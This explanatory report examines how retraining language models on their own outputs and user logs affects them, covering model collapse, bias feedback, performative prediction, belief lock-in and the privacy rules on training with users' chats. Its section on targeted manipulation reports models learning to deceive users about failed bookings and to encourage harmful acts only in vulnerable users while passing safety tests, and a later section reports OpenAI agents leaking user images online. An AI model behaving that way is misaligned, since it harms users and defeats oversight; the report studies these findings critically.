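| Rovers | 41.0 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 96.6 | 196% |

These are averages over three runs. The percentages are large because the original model performed poorly, and the fifth generation still failed at least about four-fifths of the tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. Better formatting doesn't explain all of it, because later models also produced longer successful plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's successful plans mostly had 20 steps or fewer, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

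Selection accounted for much of the gain. When the researchers trained on all the model's attempts at Blocksworld, right or wrong, the fifth generation solved 79 tasks instead of 154, despite having 4,017 training examples instead of 356. Training without selection still raised the number solved from 52 to 79, so some improvement in a loop like this may come simply from practice with the format.

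The program that checked the plans stood in for users, but unlike real users, it never made a mistake. The simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiment did, giving thanks for bookings that had gone wrong. The researchers also tested each generation on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, to see how far a model could improve from its own solutions. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on one solution to each of 356 Blocksworld tasks solved fewer than half that number. But the results don't show how well the models would do on new puzzles.

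### Model collapse and the value of fresh data

A loop can also go wrong when nobody selects which outputs to train on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that training models indiscriminately on the outputs of earlier models causes irreversible defects, which they call model collapse. The models lose rare material first. According to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, nearly all the language models the researchers retrained in this way tended to repeat phrases.

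Chance alone can make rare outputs disappear. If one in 1,000 of a model's answers mentions an unusual treatment for a disease, and the developer trains the next model on 1,000 answers, the probability that none of them mentions the treatment is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a model that only reproduces its training data would never mention the treatment, and neither would its successors. Unlike the less popular style in the two-style example, the treatment can disappear even if users like answers that mention it as much as any others.

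Whether repeated retraining causes model collapse depends on what the developer does with the older data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new outputs to the existing data, and found that adding avoids collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical to keeping models stable. A deploy-and-iterate loop can meet both conditions fairly well, since users write new prompts every day and the developer can keep its old logs. A loop that trains on the model's own answers still needs some outside source of good answers. Corrêa and colleagues kept the correct solutions from every generation and saw no sign of collapse in runs of up to ten generations, but they don't know whether selection prevents collapse or only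 delays it.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow when people and a model both add to the training data. In each round, people contribute m new examples and the model labels k more. Suppose training adds at most δ to whatever bias is in the data. The model's examples pass its current bias, b, into the next round, while people's examples add none. In the long run b can't exceed its own diluted value plus δ:

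b = b × k/(m + k) + δ, which gives b = δ × (m + k)/m.

If training adds two percentage points of bias and the model labels half of the new data, the total bias settles at no more than four points. If the model labels 80%, the limit is ten points. The bias stays bounded over any number of rounds, as long as people keep contributing and δ does not grow.

How much a bias grows over repeated retraining depends heavily on how the model chooses its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers in which nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses, and two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse, which increases the share of "nurse" labels in the next dataset. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the proportions the same. In an experiment on photographs of activities such as cooking,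 about 70% of the people in the chosen categories were labelled female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds with 80% model-made labels, its successor did so 97% of the time.

The same thing happened with text when Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a mixture of human and model-written sentence endings. When the model searched for the most likely ending, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds, more than their formula allowed. When it picked words at random according to their probability, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The proportion of toxic endings didn't grow with either method. All of this assumes that prompts stay the same from round to round, but in usage logs, prompts change over time.

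### Traits that mostly fade

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow stronger when each new model is trained on the previous one's output. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They studied seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, and a mystical tone they call bliss. They fine-tuned the first model on examples of a trait, then trained each later model on data generated by the one before it. An LLM judge scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score rose at least 15 points above the first fine-tuned model's score.

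With supervised fine-tuning on answers, most traits faded or stayed level. Some grew, but not reliably. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples of it but almost vanished when they started with 26. They repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same starting model, changing only the random numbers used later, and the growth never recurred. For sycophancy, it recurred in five of ten repeats. In separate trials on free-form documents, which imitate text collected from the web, amplification occurred in 12 of 270.

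This agrees with the two-style example, in which copying a trait doesn't by itself make it more common. When nobody prefers either style, the developer keeps both at the same rate, so the odds change only by chance.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, a form of preference training that uses pairs of answers. They always treated the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. The traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then the traits stopped growing after the second cycle.

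The setup makes the strong assumption that people always prefer the newest outputs. Users might like a little more warmth in each of three releases but find the fourth too warm, and their ratings would then start to favor less warmth. The experiment therefore shows only what would happen if users' preferences stayed constant. The results are also limited because the researchers used small models and short training runs, and scored each trait on only 12 questions.

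Amplification degraded the models' answers in ways that developers would probably notice. With supervised fine-tuning, the most superstitious model ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis. Continual preference training did less damage. The judge still rated most answers coherent, although sentences became very short. This case is more worrying because developers would be less likely to notice the problem.

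Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. That should help when drift accumulates in the model's weights, but it can't remove drift that has accumulated in the data. Corrêa and colleagues restarted from the original model in every generation, and the number of solved tasks still nearly tripled in two domains and rose about fivefold in the third, because the growing collection of solutions carried the gains forward. If users kept answers for bad reasons, a collection of those answers would presumably carry the effects forward too.

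### When a model changes the data it will meet

People adapt their requests to what a model can do, and may act on what it tells them, so each release changes the data for the next. The arguments so far leave out this effect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely.

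Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appears once the model is in use. Retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the last one produced:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(current)).

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own release produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

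Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a biased coin. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.25θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. At θ = 0, the model predicts 0.5, but the true probability is 0.70. Retraining raises the prediction to 0.70, which raises the true probability to 0.75. The next predictions are 0.75, 0.7625 and 0.7656, and they settle at about 0.767, where the prediction equals the true probability.

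Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers all react to its predictions. If it predicts a jam, they avoid the road, which stays clear. If it is then retrained on this outcome and predicts a clear road, they all return and cause a jam. Retraining keeps alternating between these two wrong predictions forever.

The theory guarantees that repeated retraining will settle on a single stable model if

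ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction and so has a single minimum. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its initial value. For each of the three assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which it fails and retraining never settles.

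Language models may not meet these conditions. The loss of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters, since many different settings produce the same behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses this by defining the data as a response to a network's predictions rather than to its parameters. But nobody has measured ε for a chatbot's users, and it may be large, since new abilities bring new kinds of request. The theory also assumes that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data, but ChatGPT's existing users changed what they asked for within a year. Retraining a language model may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will settle.

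Settling is not necessarily good either. Suppose a chatbot is bad at long legal documents, so lawyers stop bringing them. Its logs then contain no long legal documents, the developer finds nothing to fix, and retraining returns much the same model, which is stable but still bad at these documents. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model must be close to the best possible one when the model affects the data only weakly, but the case for a deploy-and-iterate loop depends on users responding strongly to the model.

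The stable model for the coin predicts heads with probability 0.767 and has an average squared error of 0.179. A model that predicted 0.90 would be overconfident, since the coin would land heads only 80% of the time, but its error would be lower, at 0.170, because its prediction would make the coin more predictable. A system that accounted for its own influence could therefore lower its error by changing what it was meant to predict, which for a chatbot would mean changing its users.

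### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings can produce this kind of influence. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that had already had safety training, talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users rated its answers, the researchers trained it on the good and bad ratings with KTO, and the new version produced the next conversations. They built about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

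In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, because they rated it highly when it did. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users, who couldn't check, that their booking had succeeded. It also learned to play down the dangers when people were wondering whether to try something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

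In the earlier experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to this kind of influence. The model learned to encourage harm in conversations with those users and gave the rest sensible advice.

Simple arithmetic shows why so few users are enough. Suppose the 98% approve only of sensible advice and the 2% only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sensible advice earns approval 98% of the time, and one that gives everyone encouragement earns it 2% of the time. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of earns approval every time. Encouraging the 2% adds only two percentage points, but it doesn't lower any other user's rating. A developer who looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

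The model could tell vulnerable users from others because each conversation included a description of the user, and the researchers had asked for descriptions of vulnerable users that implied gullibility or dependence. They report that the result did not depend on these exact cues. Real conversations would contain less obvious cues, though a chatbot that remembers earlier chats may have plenty.

The researchers tried two remedies, with disappointing results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of booking at all, for example by asking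 whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

These experiments show that training on ratings can teach a model to manipulate users, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers wrote the situations so that bad behaviour would be rewarded, and these conversations made up nearly all the training data. In a real log they would be scattered among ordinary requests. The experiments involved no real users, partly for ethical reasons. Williams and colleagues point to a study with human subjects by Wen and colleagues, carried out at about the same time, in which training on people's judgements made models better at misleading those people about factual and coding questions. In 2025, a GPT-4o update flattered users of a real product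 after training that included thumbs ratings, though OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

### Users whose tastes and beliefs follow the model

A model can also influence users without any training that rewards it for doing so. Suppose people come to like whatever they see most. In a variant of the two-style example, users keep 30% of a style's answers plus 0.3 percentage points for every percentage point of its share. At 50:50, they keep 45% of each style's answers and the shares stay the same. But if one style starts at 55%, it reaches 95% in ten rounds. The winner is whichever style happens to start ahead, whereas with fixed tastes it is the style users like better.

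*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. When a model trains only on outputs that users pick, and users' tastes drift towards what it produces, any output with a large enough early lead can take over completely. Adding enough fixed reference data leaves only one possible outcome, whatever the starting point. In the two-style variant, a little over a quarter is enough to bring the mix back to 50:50, if the fixed data contains both styles equally. The general guarantee is far more demanding because it has to cover the worst case, so it offers little guidance on how much reference data a developer would need in practice.

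*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to beliefs. It suggests that a population and its chatbot can reinforce a false belief that later evidence can't easily correct. In the paper's mathematical model, each person makes noisy measurements of some quantity and also consults a language model, whose estimate is based on everyone's beliefs. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it already reflects their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The language model then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

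Let N be the number of people plus the one language model, λ₁ the weight the language model gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the language model's. The group locks into a false belief when

(N − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Below this threshold, everyone eventually finds the truth. Above it, double counting multiplies the group's confidence each round, while new measurements add only a fixed amount of evidence, so they eventually become too weak to correct early errors. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

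The condition looks easy to meet for a chatbot with millions of users only because the language model adds up their confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

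The researchers also ran a text-based simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model held opinions taken from Reddit debates and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one end of the scale. However, the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, and the copies received no new evidence, so some convergence was built in.

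Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in the WildChat logs, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. The trend turned downwards at all three of the site's switches to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that they could examine. But over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. In an analysis of the most active users, variety declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

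Even a real drop at each switch would not establish the full loop. A new version may attract different visitors or suit different tasks, and we can't tell from the logs whether the model had learned its users' beliefs and was repeating them. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why the drops occurred and suggest randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

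## Whose conversations may be used for training

A developer's own terms, its users' settings and privacy law limit which logged conversations it can use to train its next model. These limits exclude some kinds of requests much more often than others.

### Defaults in late 2026

Most large developers train on chats from personal accounts unless the user objects, and leave out business customers unless the customer agrees.

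| Product | Trains on personal accounts? | Trains on business and API accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, if the user allows it | No, unless the customer opts in or sends feedback |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Separate terms for work and school accounts |
| Meta AI (as of May 2025) | Yes, with no clear way to opt out | – |
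| GitHub Copilot | Yes on Free, Pro and Pro+, unless the user opts out | No on Business and Enterprise |

The entry for Meta comes from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers only consumer chatbots. Copilot's rule is the newest. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 the company would train on personal users' prompts, outputs and code snippets.

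The effect of opting out varies by company. At OpenAI, it covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google turns its "Keep activity" setting on by default, according to Martisiute's *Google AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026). Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people who turn it off can't connect Gemini to Google Workspace or have it carry out tasks in a remote browser. Turning it off also doesn't stop Google from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

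Rating an answer can override a person's choice to opt out of training. If someone who has opted out gives ChatGPT a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. When a person submits feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files. *Is my data used for model training?*, an Anthropic help page with separate consumer and commercial versions, describes similar rules. Anthropic keeps the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may also train on feedback from business customers. The ratings in a developer's data can therefore come from people whose other conversations it has to leave out.

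### Anthropic's 2025 change of terms

Until August 2025, Anthropic promised not to train on consumers' chats unless its systems flagged them for safety review, the user reported them, or the user had explicitly opted in. That month, it began asking all consumer users whether it could train on their chats and their sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether their chats could be used for training. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. When Loizos (2025) reported the change in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, the deadline was 28 September. Anthropic would keep users' data for five years if they agreed and for 30 days, as before, if they refused. The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation presumably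 brought all of it under them. Anthropic said the data would make Claude better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and help its safety systems catch harmful content with fewer false alarms.

Critics objected to the design of the pop-up. *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* describes a large black "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch set to "On" by default. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

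Anthropic calls this giving users a choice, and it did ask everyone, whereas a ChatGPT user can go for years without opening the settings menu. But the switch was set to yes by default, so a person who pressed "Accept" without reading agreed to training. The share of people who agreed is therefore not good evidence of what users want. It would have been decent evidence if Anthropic had left the switch unset and required an answer. The choice has stayed the same since, through the most recent revision in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, effective in July 2026.

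### What the privacy policies disclose

King and colleagues at Stanford read 28 documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They coded the policies by hand, mostly using categories from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding. They used policies from May 2025 and added Anthropic's later change.

They conclude that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default, and that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and other identifying details from chats before training. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats.

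Some of these findings are better supported than others. Amazon's written policies don't mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface. The finding about children is partly an inference. Google trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI admit teenagers and announce no special treatment for them, so the researchers reasoned that these companies probably treat them like adults. That is plausible, but a company may have rules it doesn't publish.

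The researchers had trouble finding the rules and needed six documents for OpenAI alone. The rules are still hard to find. For example, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the sources of the company's training data without mentioning consumers' chats, which OpenAI discusses elsewhere.

Organisations get privacy by default, but individuals do not, even if they pay. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers too. King and colleagues also describe a two-tier system, but they incorrectly divide it between paying customers and the public.

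King and colleagues think users are unlikely to understand what they are agreeing to, and cite earlier research showing that people rarely read privacy policies or change default settings. This inference is reasonable, but the team studied documents and didn't question users, so it can't say how many people know that companies train on their chats. That number matters because leaving a setting on is a sign of agreement only if the user knows the setting exists.

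### Lawful basis, objection and removal in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for each use of personal data. One basis is consent, and another is "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without asking if the use is necessary for a genuine purpose and people's rights don't outweigh that purpose.

Google relies on legitimate interests to train models on Gemini chats, and on consent to train on audio and screen recordings. King and colleagues report that every company in their study that referred to the GDPR claimed legitimate interests for its data collection. The GDPR doesn't accept a pre-ticked box as consent, so a company that relied on consent could not leave training on by default.

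Legitimate interests can cover training on chats only if, among other things, using the chats is "necessary". That would be harder to argue if prompts from contracted labellers produced nearly as good a model, but developers of the large assistants have not published that comparison. The balance between the developer's interests and those of its users is also open to dispute. King and colleagues mention Clearview AI, which European authorities stopped from collecting images of people's faces without consent. Chatbot users, by contrast, deal with the company directly and can read its terms. But they also tell chatbots about their health, religion and sex lives, and legitimate interests alone do not satisfy the GDPR's stricter conditions for such data.

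When a company relies on legitimate interests to process people's data, they may object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override their interests. Objecting is fairly easy for users but much harder for other people who appear in their chats. Google acknowledges that when a user asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact, it processes data about the contact. The contact has no obvious way to find out that this has happened.

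Removing data after training is harder still. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models don't store text as a database does. But King and colleagues point out that models memorise some personal details and can repeat them, and that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data. The options companies offer fall short of removal. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111* says people can ask the company to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. This applies to the chatbot's output, not to what the model has learned. Anthropic's *Does Anthropic train on your data* notes that when users turn off training on their conversations, the change doesn't affect training runs that have already started or models already released.

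King and colleagues count three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission made companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had built with it, though none of the companies was a large language model developer. A deploy-and-iterate loop allows a milder remedy, because the developer can leave a conversation out of the next model's training data. This works only if the next model neither starts from the weights of a model trained on that conversation nor trains on that model's answers.

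### The leak of ChatGPT users' images

Data can also leak while a developer stores it for training. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 instances in which images users had uploaded to ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites at unlisted links. OpenAI got the hosts to remove most of the images.

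According to Oreskovic's *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (2026), the agents apparently took the images from OpenAI's own training data, where the company kept them in anonymised form. OpenAI did not disclose whether the images showed real people. Begeek's *Des images d'utilisateurs d'OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) reports that the company could not identify the affected users to warn them. Anonymising the images presumably made it harder for strangers to trace them to their owners, but it also prevented OpenAI from doing so.

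The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) describes the owners as people who "had agreed" to training. Mills writes that they had not opted out, which is more accurate for a setting that OpenAI switches on by default. The number of images was very small for a product of ChatGPT's size. Still, people ran this risk because they had left the setting on, in many cases perhaps without knowing about it.

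### How exclusions change the training sample

The rules also affect what the next model learns. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, some of them about work documents.

| Group | Requests | Requests about work documents |
|---|---|---|
| Business accounts | 300 | 120 |
| Personal accounts, opted out | 100 | 30 |
| Personal accounts, training on | 600 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 |

Work documents make up 21% of what people ask but only 10% of what the developer may train on. If f is the fraction of requests that the rules exclude, the error is

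share in training data − true share = f × (share among included requests − share among excluded requests).

Here the error is 0.4 × (10% − 37.5%), or −11 percentage points. The error is small if the rules exclude few requests, or if the excluded requests are much like the rest. It doesn't depend on the size of the log, so a developer with a billion requests in these proportions would have the same error.

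In this example, the developer can correct the mix with little loss by counting each request about work documents 2.1 times and each of the others about 0.88 times. The usual formula then gives the 600 requests an effective sample size of about 529. But the developer has to know that the true share of work documents is 21%, which it can learn only by measuring traffic that it may not train on. It also has to assume that work documents from personal accounts resemble those from business accounts, which is probably false if freelancers upload invoices and companies upload merger contracts.

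The actual exclusions also fall on particular groups of users. The products that OpenAI excludes from training by default include ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and its API. OpenAI had earlier trained InstructGPT on prompts that API customers entered in the Playground, after notifying them. heise's *Only with opt-out* reports that Copilot's new rule also exempts students and teachers who get the Pro plan free. Employers exclude more data through their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. The data left for training a coding model will include a good deal of code from hobby projects and freelance work, and rather less from the large private codebases that companies pay to have maintained.

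### Default inclusion or asking first

Developers argue that wide inclusion makes models better for everyone. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, says that more varied conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, points to internal tests in which data from Microsoft employees raised the rate at which programmers accepted suggestions. This supports the value of usage data, but it also shows that a company can get such data from its own staff. Even a critic like the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that more data tends to make these tools more accurate, and asks only that people always be able to opt out.

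King and colleagues want the law to require opt-in for training on users' conversations, because most people never change a default. They also object to the name of OpenAI's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is meant to make people feel guilty about turning it off.

Asking users for permission first would reduce the amount of data, but the largest companies would still have enough. If only a tenth of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2025 had come from people who had agreed to training, a type of request that makes up one message in 100,000 would still have appeared about 2,650 times a day. The reduction would matter much more to a small developer with 100,000 messages a day, which would get one example every ten days instead of one a day.

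Bias is a better argument for including conversations by default. Suppose people who allow training and people who don't differ by five percentage points in how often they make some kind of request. By the formula above, the error is half a point if people who opt out make a tenth of the requests, and 4.5 points if people who never opt in make nine-tenths of them. But developers already accept this kind of bias by leaving out business customers, whose requests probably differ from other people's by more than five points. They could reduce either bias by paying volunteers from the missing groups to share their conversations.

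Including users' conversations by default is therefore hardest to justify at the companies that gain the most data from it. If companies required every user to choose yes or no, with neither option preselected, more people would probably agree than if the setting were off by default, and their consent would be deliberate.
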